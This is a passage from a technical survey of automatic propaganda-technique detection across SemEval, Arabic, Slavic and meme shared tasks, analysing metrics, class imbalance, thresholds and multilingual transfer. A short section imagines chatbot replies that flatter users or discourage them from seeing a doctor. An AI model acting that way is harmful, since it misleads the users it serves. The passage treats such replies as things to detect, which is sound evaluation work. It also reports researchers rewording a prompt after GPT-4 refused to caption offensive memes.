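In discussing their results, Da San Martino and colleagues call doubt the hardest technique to recognise and say that even a combination of 13 systems reached only 0.18 on it. This contradicts their tables, in which 22 of the 31 teams scored above 0.50 on doubt. The winning team's lowest score by far was on the bandwagon group.

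Scores on rare techniques are also unstable. ApplicaAI, the overall winner, had an F1 on the bandwagon group of 0.80 on the development articles and 0.08 on the test articles. The development set has only 1,063 marked phrases in all, so probably just a handful belong to this group, and a few lucky answers are enough for a high score. The tenth-placed team scored 0.29 on the same group in the test, more than three times ApplicaAI's score, but this may not mean its system was better at recognising bandwagons.

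### What the overall score hides

Suppose annotators have marked 100 phrases, of which 80 are loaded language, 15 are doubt and 5 are straw men. One system labels every phrase "loaded language". Another uses all three labels, but it mislabels 12 of the loaded language phrases as doubt and 8 as straw men, and it mislabels 3 of the doubt phrases and 1 of the straw men as loaded language.

| | Always "loaded language" | Tries to tell them apart |
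|---|---|---|
| Loaded language named correctly | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Doubt named correctly | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Straw men named correctly | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Accuracy, or micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Macro F1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The first system has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 on loaded language, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 on the other two techniques is zero, so its macro F1 is 0.89/3, or 0.30. It would win a competition that ranked systems by accuracy, although it has learned nothing about any technique.

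Real rankings have the same weakness. In SemEval-2023, where systems had to list the techniques in each paragraph, the team APatt won the English contest with a micro F1 of 0.376. Its macro F1 was 0.129, and nine other teams did better on that measure. The gap was smaller for ApplicaAI in 2020, where the plain average of the 14 scores in the table is 0.49, against 0.64 overall. That competition had fewer techniques, its organisers had merged or dropped the rarest ones, and the systems didn't have to find the phrases first.

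The gap persists in newer work. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences containing any of 23 techniques. Its classifier averages a micro F1 of 0.42 and a macro F1 of 0.24 across nine languages.

### Few examples

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error over all the examples. A small improvement on loaded language affects thousands of examples, whereas learning to recognise straw men affects 15 and so barely reduces the total. When the network can't clearly separate two labels, the more common one is also the safer guess. Fifteen examples are also too few to show the many ways a writer might distort an opponent's view. The English part of the 2023 dataset contains 3,467 instances of loaded language, 25 of whataboutism and four of appeal to time, and those four are the total for training, development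 and testing combined.

But the number of examples only partly explains ApplicaAI's scores. Flag-waving had fewer examples than exaggeration and scored nearly twice as high. Causal oversimplification had more examples than slogans or false dilemmas, yet scored less than half as high as either.

A more balanced collection doesn't close the gap either. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) covers parliamentary debates and social media posts. The most common of its 25 techniques has 1,110 instances and the least common has 74, a ratio of 15 to 1, compared with 170 to 1 in the 2019 corpus. The paper's simple baseline, which had to name the technique in a marked fragment, still had a macro F1 of 0.19 on the Bulgarian texts, against a micro F1 of 0.34. The baseline is weak and had little training data, so this is a lower bound on what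 software can do, but it suggests that some techniques are hard to identify for reasons other than scarcity.

### Missing context

The baseline for the Slavic corpus used only the fragment, represented as sequences of three to five characters. It had some success with loaded language, name calling, flag-waving and conversation killers, which often use recognisable words. It did worse on distractions and simplifications, which can be worded like any other argument.

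Piskorski and colleagues report that human annotators found the same kinds of techniques hard to identify. To recognise a straw man, a reader has to remember what the opponent said and notice that the new version differs slightly. Whataboutism and red herrings are hard to spot in a wide-ranging debate, where a change of topic can seem relevant. False equivalence looks fair because it presents two positions side by side, and a reader needs to understand the issue to see that the comparison fails.

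More training examples won't help much if the detector lacks the information it needs. When Jose and colleagues examined their detector's flags by hand, they found that it recognised hyperbole well but couldn't tell an exaggeration from an accurate description of something extreme. One flagged sentence described Pennsylvania's electoral map as among the most gerrymandered, and judging whether that is an exaggeration requires knowledge of the other maps. The detector also labelled a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and it could treat a sentence as name calling when it only reported that fans had called a goalkeeper useless.

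The evidence is mixed on whether giving the software more of the article helps. Several of the best systems in 2020 used the sentence around the marked phrase, while another team found that context didn't improve its results. An extra sentence can show that a criticism is a quotation, but it won't reveal a straw man if the opponent's real view appears ten paragraphs earlier, or nowhere in the article.

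### Inconsistent labels

Annotators disagree more about some techniques than others, and inconsistent labels do more damage when a technique has few examples. Mislabeling three phrases out of 2,547 will hardly affect a classifier, but mislabeling three out of 15 makes a fifth of its examples of that technique wrong. Missed phrases also do damage, because a straw man that both annotators overlooked becomes a training example of ordinary text.

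Casting doubt provides the clearest evidence that labels matter separately from the number of examples, because the technique is not rare. Jose and colleagues had hundreds of examples, and their classifier reached an F1 of 0.76 on the news corpus. But in the 200 Llama 3.1 articles that people also labelled, the annotators' counts of doubt agreed with one another only at a kappa of 0.30 to 0.46. The classifier's counts agreed with theirs at 0.03 to 0.37, depending on the annotator, and the team dropped doubt from its analysis. Inconsistent labels probably don't fully explain this, since the classifier had mainly learned to flag questions and the articles came from a different kind of writer than the news corpus did.

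All of these problems occur together for straw men and red herrings, so it is hard to say how much each contributes, and fixing only one may achieve little.

### Remedies for imbalance

Most remedies change what the classifier learns from:

- Resampling repeats examples of rare techniques, discards examples of common ones, or does both.
- A weighted loss makes mistakes on rare techniques count for more during training. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, one straw man in the 2019 corpus would count as much as 170 instances of loaded language.
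- Synthetic examples are altered copies of real ones. Researchers replace words with synonyms, or translate a passage into another language and back.

Piskorski and colleagues describe what each team in the 2023 competition did, which gives a rough idea of how well these methods worked on English news.

| Team | Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APatt | Weighted average of several models' predictions | 0.376 | 0.129 |
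| SheffieldVeraAI | Weighted loss | 0.368 | 0.172 |
| Appeal for attention | Translated examples and synonyms | 0.363 | 0.166 |
| NLUBot101 | Full definitions of the techniques, added examples from other languages | 0.361 | 0.197 |
| TeamAmpa | Repeated examples of rare techniques | 0.325 | 0.158 |
| CLaC | Translated articles containing rare techniques | 0.309 | 0.071 |
| Organisers' baseline | Single words and pairs of words | 0.195 | 0.069 |
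| QUST | Weighted loss and resampling | 0.135 | 0.103 |

The four teams with the highest macro F1 all used one of these remedies, and three of them scored less than 0.02 below the winner on micro F1. But CLaC's macro F1 was barely above the baseline's, and QUST, which combined two remedies, fell below the baseline on micro F1. QUST may have overcorrected and assigned rare labels too freely. The teams also used different language models and training data, so we can't tell from the table how much any one method contributed.

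Controlled measurements are scarcer, and the gains are small. Jose and colleagues found that combining the removal of common examples with the addition of synthetic ones raised F1 by about 3%, but only for their six fairly common techniques. A team in the 2020 competition reported a 5% improvement at finding spans after adding 3,000 near-paraphrases of marked phrases. Neither figure shows a gain on the rarest techniques. Repeating or rewording 15 straw men enlarges the training set without adding any new straw men. In 2020 the team UMSIForeseer combined both kinds of resampling and still scored zero on causal oversimplification, false dilemmas and the whataboutism group.

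### Separate classifiers and merged labels

Another approach is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each technique, so that no classifier has to choose between loaded language and straw man. Jose and colleagues report that six separate classifiers did significantly better than one classifier for all six techniques, with an average F1 of 0.82.

That score may overstate performance. A much larger gain, from 0.30 to 0.82, came from making the task easier by asking whether a sentence contains a technique instead of asking for the exact phrase. The F1 for name calling, 0.84, is also lower than both its precision and its recall, which can't happen when all three are calculated on the same set of cases. The figures are therefore probably averages over sentences with and without the technique, and the scores for sentences that contain it could be lower.

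Separate classifiers also need enough examples to learn from. Solomon, a team in the 2020 competition, used them for the rare techniques but scored 0.05 on the bandwagon group and zero on the whataboutism group.

Merging rare labels gives a classifier more examples per label, but the organisers' mergers in 2020 don't seem to have helped much. The whataboutism group had slightly more examples than false dilemma, but ApplicaAI's F1 was 0.28 on the group and 0.51 on false dilemma. The bandwagon group had almost as many examples as conversation killer, but ApplicaAI's F1 was 0.08 on the group and 0.39 on conversation killer. A likely reason is that the merged techniques share little wording. The organisers didn't run the competition with separate labels, so the scores might have been worse without the mergers.

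*Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) proposes a way to use broad categories while keeping the specific labels. It groups 20 persuasion techniques into seven categories. A language model first chooses a category, then looks for the techniques within it, so it has fewer labels to choose from at each step. But if the model chooses the wrong category, it can't find the right technique in the second step.

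The simplest solution is to drop rare techniques, but this makes a detector look more complete than it is. Jose and colleagues write that their detector can reliably catch 68% of the annotated instances in the 2019 corpus. But 68% is the share of instances that belong to the five techniques they kept after dropping doubt. The detector misses some of those instances, so it must catch less than 68%.

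### Using definitions

A definition gives a model information about a technique even when there are hardly any examples. NLUBot101, which had the highest English macro F1 in 2023, started from a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. The team paired each paragraph with a description of each technique and had the model decide whether the description applied. Full definitions from the annotators' handbook worked better than single words or short phrases. The system's macro F1 was about 50% higher than APatt's, though the additional examples from other languages may have contributed.

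Large language models can follow definitions without further training, which may make them less dependent on how common a technique is. In the October 2026 comparison by Afroz and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.2 with instructions only and GPT-4o-mini with one example each had almost the same average F1 whether or not common techniques counted for more. Tuning seems to undo this, because both the fine-tuned Mistral and the Mistral with an automatically improved prompt scored higher when common techniques counted for more.

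The two untuned models performed more evenly across common and rare techniques, partly because they did poorly on the common ones too. A stronger model that can process a whole article and has the background knowledge might do much better on straw men and false equivalence, which are hard to detect mainly because they depend on context. A definition can't settle cases where the annotators disagree.

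### Rare tactics in chatbot replies

The tactics that worry a chatbot's developer most may be rare even in a large sample of conversations. Suppose a sample contains 990 replies that exaggerate how good the user's work is and 10 that discourage a user from seeing a doctor. A detector that finds all the exaggeration and none of the medical replies has a pooled recall of 99%. Its macro recall is 50%, which indicates a problem, but the developer needs the recall for each tactic to see that the detector misses every medical reply.

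Ten cases are also too few to measure recall well. A detector that finds five of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Finding 50 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. At this rate, a developer would need a sample of 10,000 replies from ordinary use to collect 100 such cases, and some users would already have taken the advice. It is safer to produce the replies in advance, by testing the chatbot in situations where it has a reason to give bad advice, and to have people label them. But the developer would still need a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate precision, because harmful replies are so rare in normal use that false alarms could far outnumber them even at a low false alarm rate.

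## Do the detectors work in other languages?

Nearly all the detectors described so far work on English text, but a chatbot replies in whatever language its user writes in. Since 2022, several competitions have tested detectors in other languages, sometimes without giving teams any labelled examples in the test language. The best systems found some techniques in every language, but scores varied widely, partly because the test data differed.

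### Nine languages at SemEval

In one part of the 2023 SemEval competition, teams had to list which of the 23 techniques occurred in each paragraph of a news article. Piskorski and colleagues provided labelled training articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. They revealed three more languages, Spanish, Greek and Georgian, only when they released the test articles, so teams had no labelled text from the competition to train on in those languages. Fourteen of the 22 teams submitted results in all nine languages. The baseline in the table is a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of words.

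| Language | Training articles | Test articles | Marked spans per test paragraph | Baseline micro F1 | Best micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 227 | 61 | 4.0 | 0.397 | 0.550 |
| German | 132 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.317 | 0.513 |
| French | 158 | 50 | 3.3 | 0.240 | 0.469 |
| Georgian | 0 | 29 | 1.4 | 0.138 | 0.457 |
| Polish | 145 | 47 | 1.5 | 0.179 | 0.430 |
| Russian | 143 | 72 | 1.6 | 0.207 | 0.387 |
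| Spanish | 0 | 30 | 1.7 | 0.248 | 0.381 |
| English | 446 | 54 | 2.0 | 0.195 | 0.376 |
| Greek | 0 | 64 | 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.267 |

In Italian, even the simple baseline scored higher than the best English system, so the last column does not rank how well detectors handle each language.

Scores differ between languages partly because annotators marked techniques much more densely in some than in others. A program that flags every paragraph for a technique gets an F1 of 0.67 if the technique occurs in half of them, but 0.10 if it occurs in one out of 20. Italian, which has the highest score, has about four marked spans per paragraph in its test articles, while Greek, which has the lowest, has fewer than one. Density doesn't explain everything, though, since Georgian has sparser labels than English but a higher score.

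The mix of techniques also differs between languages. In the German articles, name calling is almost five times as common as loaded language, while in the Italian ones, loaded language is twice as common as name calling. German and Italian journalists may write differently, but the annotators may also have drawn the line between these labels in different places, as they did with the word for "fascists". Repetition varies even more, with 938 instances in the English articles and 17 in the German ones. Part of that difference probably comes from older annotation instructions, because the English articles came from the 2019 corpus and the organisers only adjusted the existing labels to fit the new list.

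The English test articles also have about twice as many marked techniques per article as the English training articles. This may help explain why English had the second-lowest score despite having by far the most training articles. The Georgian score is uncertain because it rests on only 218 marked spans, which include no examples of three of the 23 techniques.

### One model for all languages

The best system overall came from KInITVeraAI, a team at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava. It ranked first in six languages, including Greek and Georgian, and missed first place in Spanish by less than 0.001. Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023) describe its simple design in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa already trained on text in many languages, on the labelled paragraphs in all six training languages at once. This helps with techniques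 that are scarce in one language. For example, the Italian articles contain only 11 instances of whataboutism, but the French ones contain 93.

Hromadka and colleagues also tried translating everything into English and fine-tuning an English model. On the development articles, this model reached a micro F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the multilingual one. They suspect translation loses nuances that matter for recognising techniques. Model size made a bigger difference, since a smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa reached only 0.34.

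A system's performance on new languages depended heavily on its design. SheffieldVeraAI, which came second in English, averaged 0.40 on the six training languages and 0.23 on the three new ones. KInITVeraAI's average fell only from 0.45 to 0.37. Both teams had the same test articles, so differences in the data can't explain why SheffieldVeraAI's average fell so much more.

### What a threshold does

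For each paragraph, KInITVeraAI's model gives every technique a probability between 0 and 1. The software reports the techniques whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a set of paragraphs contains 100 correct labels, and a detector produces these results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Labels reported | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
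| 0.3 | 90 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The model is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 50 labels, and F1 rises even though only 20 of them are right. To see why, it helps to write the formula for F1 in another way:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (reported labels + true labels).

Reporting one more label adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the label has a probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore tends to rise whenever p is more than half the current F1. If its probabilities are accurate, a detector with an F1 of 0.5 gains from reporting any label that is more than 25% likely to be right, so a threshold of 0.5 is too strict for a task this hard.

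Hromadka and colleagues found their threshold by experiment. Lowering it to 0.29 raised the multilingual model's micro F1 on the development articles from 0.451 to 0.487, and its macro F1 from 0.224 to 0.275. Before the change, pooling the labels from the multilingual and English models had worked best, with a micro F1 of 0.477. Afterwards, the multilingual model alone did slightly better than pooling, probably because pooling adds labels, much as a lower threshold does.

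To choose a threshold for the surprise languages, Hromadka and colleagues trained the model without two of the six training languages and tested it on those two. The best threshold fell to 0.25, which they attribute to the model being less confident in languages it hasn't trained on. The formula also predicts a lower threshold when F1 is lower. In the final system, they used 0.30 for the training languages and 0.28 for the surprise languages. They set both slightly above the best experimental values because the final model had more training data and would probably be more confident.

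Piskorski and colleagues write that the team adjusted the threshold for each language, but the team in fact used a single value for all six training languages because it feared that separate values would overfit the development articles. This may have hurt its result in English, where a threshold of 0.225 worked best on the development articles and the team finished fourth, its lowest rank.

A threshold chosen for one language can fail in another even if the detector ranks labels equally well in both. Suppose the detector in the table gives every label a probability 0.2 lower in a new language. With the threshold still at 0.3, it reports only the 40 labels in the first row, and its F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.43. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 restores the original score without further training.

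### Arabic tweets and news

The first Arabic competition, in 2022, used a dataset of 930 tweets from leading news outlets in each Arab country and from international broadcasters such as BBC Arabic and Russia Today (Alam, Mubarak and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task on Propaganda Detection in Arabic*). Three annotators marked spans in each tweet, then settled the final labels with a consolidator. The guidelines listed 20 techniques, but none of the tweets used bandwagon, straw man or *reductio ad Hitlerum*.

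The best system at listing the techniques in an Arabic tweet had a micro F1 of 0.649, higher than any score in the 2023 SemEval table. But loaded language makes up half of the marked instances in the test tweets and name calling another quarter. A system could score well by finding just these two, so the higher score doesn't mean that techniques are easier to detect in Arabic. The same system's macro F1 was only 0.185. Only three teams tried the task that also required marking the spans, and the best score was 0.396.

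Both winning systems used AraBERT, a version of BERT trained on Arabic text. The evidence on whether English examples help is mixed. *IITD at the WANLP 2022 Shared Task* (Mittal and Nakov, 2022) describes a system that came second in both tasks and reports that adding a much larger English corpus, either in English or translated into Arabic, didn't improve it. But the team that won the listing task used translated English examples. Both teams drew on a corpus of English news articles, so any difficulty could come from the change of genre as well as language.

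In 2023, a new competition, ArAIEval, added paragraphs from news articles. One task was to say whether each tweet or paragraph contained any technique, and another was to list the techniques. *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports 2,427 training texts and 503 test texts for the yes-or-no task. *UL & UM6P at ArAIEval Shared Task* (Lamsiyah, 2023) describes the system that was best at listing techniques, with a micro F1 of 0.567.

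The same system came fourth on the yes-or-no task with a score of 0.752. In the training data, 79% of the texts contain a technique. If the share was similar in the test data, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored higher.

The ArAIEval shared task moved to marking spans in 2024. *MemeMind at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2024) describes one entry, which relied on pre-trained language models. Spans are harder to mark in Arabic because a single word can contain a conjunction, a preposition and a pronoun, as in "wabikutubihim" ("and with their books"). A transformer may split this word into several tokens and label only some of them, so the software needs a rule for deciding whether the whole word belongs to the span. *Nullpointer at ArAIEval Shared Task* (Oflazer, 2024) concentrates on this step.

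### From news to parliamentary debates

The next competition changed the genre as well as the languages. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) tested systems on parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, and on Russian texts that they describe mainly as social media posts. Teams had to say whether each paragraph contained any of 25 techniques, then list the ones it contained. They could train on earlier collections of news and memes, plus a small set of newly labelled debates and Russian texts, but the organisers provided no labelled Croatian text.

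| Language | F1 from flagging every paragraph | Best F1, any technique | Baseline micro F1, listing techniques | Best micro F1, listing techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Croatian | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Polish | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Russian | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Slovene | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The organisers conclude that detecting persuasion in a paragraph is relatively simple. This seems right for the debates, but on the Russian paragraphs, three quarters of which contain a technique, the best system barely beat a program that flags every paragraph. The organisers write that scores for listing the techniques used were still too low for practical use, even for the easier techniques.

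Croatian had the highest scores on both tasks despite having no training data. The test set was small, with only 74 paragraphs. Those containing any technique had nearly eight marked spans each, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The result still shows that a detector can work in a language for which it has no labelled examples, at least when it has trained on closely related languages such as Slovene.

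The baseline was a smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa with a threshold of 0.3 in every language. Its micro F1 for listing techniques ranged from 0.02 on the Russian texts to 0.44. The Russian score may mean that few of the correct labels reached the threshold. The organisers don't report the baseline's scores at other thresholds, so it is unclear how much a separate threshold for each language would have helped.

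The competition gives only a rough idea of whether detectors trained on news also work on debates. In Polish, the best micro F1 was 0.43 on news in 2023 and 0.42 on debates in 2025. The 2025 winner used language models without fine-tuning them, but Gradient-Flush, a fine-tuned system, reached 0.41. This suggests that performance fell little in the move to debates, though the teams had some labelled debates to train on and the two competitions used different lists of techniques. In Russian, the best score fell from 0.39 on news to 0.30.

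The organisers take the Russian results as a sign that systems transfer poorly from debates to news. But their paper calls the Russian test texts news articles in some places and social media posts in others. In their 2026 paper on the Slavic corpus, which overlaps with the competition's data, Piskorski and colleagues say the Russian texts are Telegram posts. The competition didn't include a clear test of transfer, which would train one system on news and another on debates, then compare them on the same debates.

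### Language models without training examples

PSAL_NLP, the team of Julia Jose and Rachel Greenstadt, won at listing techniques in Polish and Bulgarian. They prompted two small OpenAI models without training examples, and split the techniques between two prompts to avoid overloading the models with 25 definitions at once. PSAL_NLP had the highest macro F1 in every language except Croatian, while fine-tuned systems had the highest micro F1 in Croatian, Russian and Slovene. This fits the earlier evidence that prompted models perform more evenly across common and rare techniques.

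FactUE, the strongest team at detecting whether a paragraph contained any technique, used GPT-4 to prepare training data by rewriting texts in neutral language while keeping their meaning. This let the classifier learn to tell persuasive style from subject matter. A developer could pair chatbot replies with neutral rewrites in the same way, but the benefit may be small, since FactUE never beat the baseline by more than 0.02.

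In the 2026 paper, Piskorski and colleagues tested five language models on an easier version of the task: sorting single sentences into the six broad groups of techniques, again without examples. Google's Gemma 3 did best, with a micro F1 of 0.40 in Bulgarian, 0.36 in Polish and 0.28 in Russian. All five models were more than a year old when the paper appeared, so newer ones may do considerably better.

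The paper attributes the poor results of its fine-tuned Russian model to having less training data in Russian. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted models also did worst in Russian, and they were given no training data in any of the languages. The Russian posts may be harder to judge, or their labels may be less consistent.

A detector can also do well on a technique in one language and fail on it in another. The fine-tuned Polish model had an F1 of 0.61 on appeals to values, while the Bulgarian model scored zero. The Polish model had 176 training sentences with this technique and the Bulgarian one had 41.

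### Moving a detector to a new language

A developer whose detector works on English chatbot replies can reasonably try it in other languages, especially if the detector uses a large multilingual model. Some extra training data may come from existing collections, such as those Piskorski and colleagues mention of about 21,000 tweets by diplomats and other authorities in English and Spanish, and about 9,500 Telegram posts in Ukrainian and Russian. But these are public messages, and their techniques and wording may differ from those of a chatbot's reply to one person.

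The developer would need people to label some chatbot replies in each new language, both to set the threshold and to measure the detector's errors. This takes far fewer examples than training, though a threshold based on a handful of cases could be badly off. Until those labels exist, the developer can estimate a threshold as Hromadka and colleagues did, by leaving out some labeled languages and testing on them.

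Without this step, comparisons between languages can mislead. If a detector flags 4% of a chatbot's replies in English and 2% in Georgian, the chatbot may be less manipulative in Georgian, or the detector may assign lower probabilities to Georgian text. The threshold with the best F1 may also be too low for warnings shown to users, since 40 of the 90 labels reported at a threshold of 0.3 in the invented example were wrong.

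## How are techniques detected in memes?

Memes are pictures, usually photographs with a short text on top, that people share on social media. For example, a meme might put the words "Huge crowd for the senator tonight" over a photograph of empty chairs. The text alone is harmless, even flattering, and the photograph could have been taken before the audience arrived, but together they mock the senator as unpopular. A detector that reads only the text would miss the mockery.

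Dimitrov and colleagues, who organised the 2021 SemEval competition on memes, give a real example of this kind, in which the words and the picture together suggest that Joe Biden is unpopular. Another example attacks the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar. In the text, annotators marked "hate" as loaded language and "terrorist" as name calling. When they saw the picture, they also labelled the meme as a smear, because the picture shows that the exchange targets Omar, and as *reductio ad Hitlerum*, because the meme presents hating Donald Trump as something terrorists do.

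### What the picture adds

The competition, SemEval-2021 Task 6, used 950 English memes from 26 public Facebook groups, most of them about US and Canadian politics. Teams had 687 memes for training, 63 for development and 200 for testing. Two of the three tasks they could enter used only the text and covered 20 techniques, while the third used the whole meme and covered all 22.

| Task | Teams | Baseline micro F1 | Best micro F1 |
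|---|---|---|---|
| List the techniques in the text | 16 | 0.374 | 0.593 |
| Mark and name the spans in the text | 8 | 0.010 | 0.482 |
| List the techniques in the whole meme | 15 | 0.354 | 0.581 |

The baseline for spans marks text at random, while the other two baselines always predict the most common technique. The best span score is almost twice the 0.249 that newspeak reached on news in 2019. Memes average fewer than two sentences, so a system has much less ordinary text to flag by mistake.

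The picture may have made a substantial difference even though the first and third scores are close, because the correct answers also changed. Annotators labelled the text first, then labelled the whole meme with those labels in view. They assigned 1,642 labels to the text and 2,452 to the whole meme, so they added about a third of the whole-meme labels only after seeing the picture. (The organisers print a total of 2,488, which apparently also counts the 36 memes with no technique.) Some of the added labels may be techniques that annotators noticed only because they took a second look.

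The effect varied greatly by technique. Smears rose from 263 to 602, making them the most common technique in whole memes, and glittering generalities rose from 44 to 112. Loaded language, which depends on the choice of words, rose only from 489 to 492.

### Joining text and image

The simplest way to use both the picture and the words is to train a separate model for each. An image model such as ResNet turns the picture into a list of numbers, as BERT does with the words. In late fusion, each model makes its own prediction and the software averages the two. In middle fusion, the software joins the two lists, and another network makes a single prediction from them.

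Averaging the predictions of a text model and an image model fails when the answer depends on how the words and picture relate. Suppose a collection pairs the captions "Huge crowd tonight" and "Nobody came tonight" with pictures of a full hall and an empty one, in equal numbers of all four combinations. A meme is sarcastic when its caption contradicts its picture, so half the memes with each caption are sarcastic, as are half of those with each picture. The best estimate either model can give is therefore a 50% chance of sarcasm for every meme, and the average is also 50%. A model that processes the words and picture together can learn that a contradiction between them indicates sarcasm.

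Researchers detect techniques in memes with joint vision-language models. These models learn to relate words to parts of an image by training on captioned pictures, and researchers then fine-tune them on labelled memes. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) compared these models on the competition's memes.

| Model | Input | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
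| ResNet-152 | Image | 0.299 | 0.080 |
| BERT | Text | 0.377 | 0.156 |
| BERT and ResNet-152, late fusion | Both | 0.307 | 0.011 |
| BERT and ResNet-152, middle fusion | Both | 0.381 | 0.106 |
| VisualBERT, joint model | Both | 0.483 | 0.119 |

VisualBERT had the highest micro F1, and the paper concludes that detecting techniques in memes requires both text and image. But BERT, which used only the text, had the highest macro F1. The images probably helped mainly with common techniques such as smears, and the models had only 687 training memes to learn the others from.

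The competition results don't clearly favour joint models either. The winning team, Alpha, combined several models, including a joint one. MinD used late fusion and came second, scoring 0.566 to Alpha's 0.581. MinD also won the task of listing techniques in the text, so a strong text model may have mattered more than how the team added the picture. *Volta at SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) argues that joint training should work better than simple fusion, but Volta's system, which used three joint models, came fifth with 0.521.

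### Partial credit for the right group

SemEval-2024 Task 4 was much larger, with 7,000 memes for training and 1,500 for testing. The training memes were all in English, but the test also included memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic. The organisers arranged the 22 techniques in a hierarchy, with broad categories such as ethos (character), pathos (emotion) and logos (reasoning), and scored systems by hierarchical F1.

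This measure gives credit for choosing a wrong technique from the right group. The scoring software adds every group that contains a label to that label, except the top category, "persuasion", which contains everything. It does this for both the correct labels and the detector's, then calculates precision, recall and F1 as usual. For example, if the correct label is straw man and the only group above it is distraction, the correct set becomes "straw man, distraction".

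| Detector's answer | Set after adding the group | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Straw man, distraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red herring | Red herring, distraction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distraction | Distraction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Loaded language | Loaded language, manipulative wording | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ordinary F1 would give "red herring" a score of zero. If there were another level of groups above distraction, "red herring" would share two of three labels with the correct set and score 0.67.

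The third row shows that a detector can score higher by naming only the group than by naming the wrong technique. If a detector always gets the group right and gets the technique right with probability q, naming the technique scores 0.5 + 0.5q on average. Naming only the group scores 0.67, so it is the better choice when q is below one third.

Partial credit also raises the scores of poor systems. In *UkrMeme*, Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026) randomly assigned techniques to 158 of the 2021 test memes, in proportion to how often each technique occurred, and got a hierarchical F1 of 0.376. The same predictions would score lower on the flat scale used in 2021, so scores on the two scales aren't comparable.

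### Turning pictures into words

Another way to combine text and image is to have one model describe the picture and a language model classify the description along with the meme's text. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2024) tested this on English memes from the development set. RoBERTa reached a hierarchical F1 of 0.667 from the text alone. Adding the image through a separate encoder lowered the score to 0.652, while adding a caption written by GPT-4 raised it to 0.699. Using all three gave 0.711.

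The team attributes this to image encoders learning to recognise what a picture shows, whereas memes often use pictures as metaphors. But the captions contained interpretation as well as description, because the team told GPT-4 that memes are common in disinformation campaigns and asked what the person posting each one was trying to convey. Some of the gain may therefore come from that interpretation and from GPT-4's knowledge of politics. Captions from a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, raised RoBERTa's score only to 0.678.

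The team didn't have time to run the combined system on the test memes, so it submitted the version that used only the text and GPT-4's captions. For the other languages, it translated the text into English.

| Test language | Baseline hierarchical F1 | BCAmirs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.447 | 0.705 | 3 of 15 |
| Bulgarian | 0.500 | 0.627 | 1 of 9 |
| Macedonian | 0.555 | 0.637 | 1 of 9 |
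| Arabic | 0.486 | 0.526 | 1 of 7 |

The last three scores were the best in the competition, but the Arabic one beat the baseline by only 0.04. The team did much worse in these languages when it had to list techniques from the text alone, scoring 0.39 to 0.45. The team attributes the drop partly to having no image to caption. But the baselines also dropped, and the team's lead over them stayed about the same, so these results don't show that captions helped outside English.

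A caption can also omit details that the classifier needs and cannot recover. GPT-4 refused to describe some memes because of their content, so Abaskohi and colleagues wrote a second prompt explaining that the aim was to detect such memes. In the fewer than 10 cases per 1,000 where this also failed, they used LLaVA's caption. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with hateful memes. Language models refused to explain them or toned down the offensive words that a classifier needed, until the team explicitly asked for those words.

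Meguellati and colleagues replaced each picture in the 2024 persuasion memes with an automatic caption, had a language model correct the caption, and added the model's explanation of the meme. They report that training on this text worked about as well as training on captions and explanations written by people. Crowdworkers cost about $1,100 for 2,000 memes, while Llama 3.1 cost $3 for all 9,500. However, the comparison favours the language models because people had described only 1,000 of the 7,000 training memes, so it doesn't show that a machine-written explanation is as useful as a human one.

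### Multimodal models without training

Newer language models can process images without a separate captioning step, but the early ones were poor at this task. When Abaskohi and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the image and text without any training examples, it reached a hierarchical F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.63 after fine-tuning.

Andrushko and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, also without examples. They used the 158 memes from the 2021 test set, with the English text replaced by a Ukrainian translation, and 200 wartime memes from Ukrainian sources. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did best on both sets.

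| GPT-4.1-mini's input | Translated memes | Original Ukrainian memes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.556 | 0.343 |
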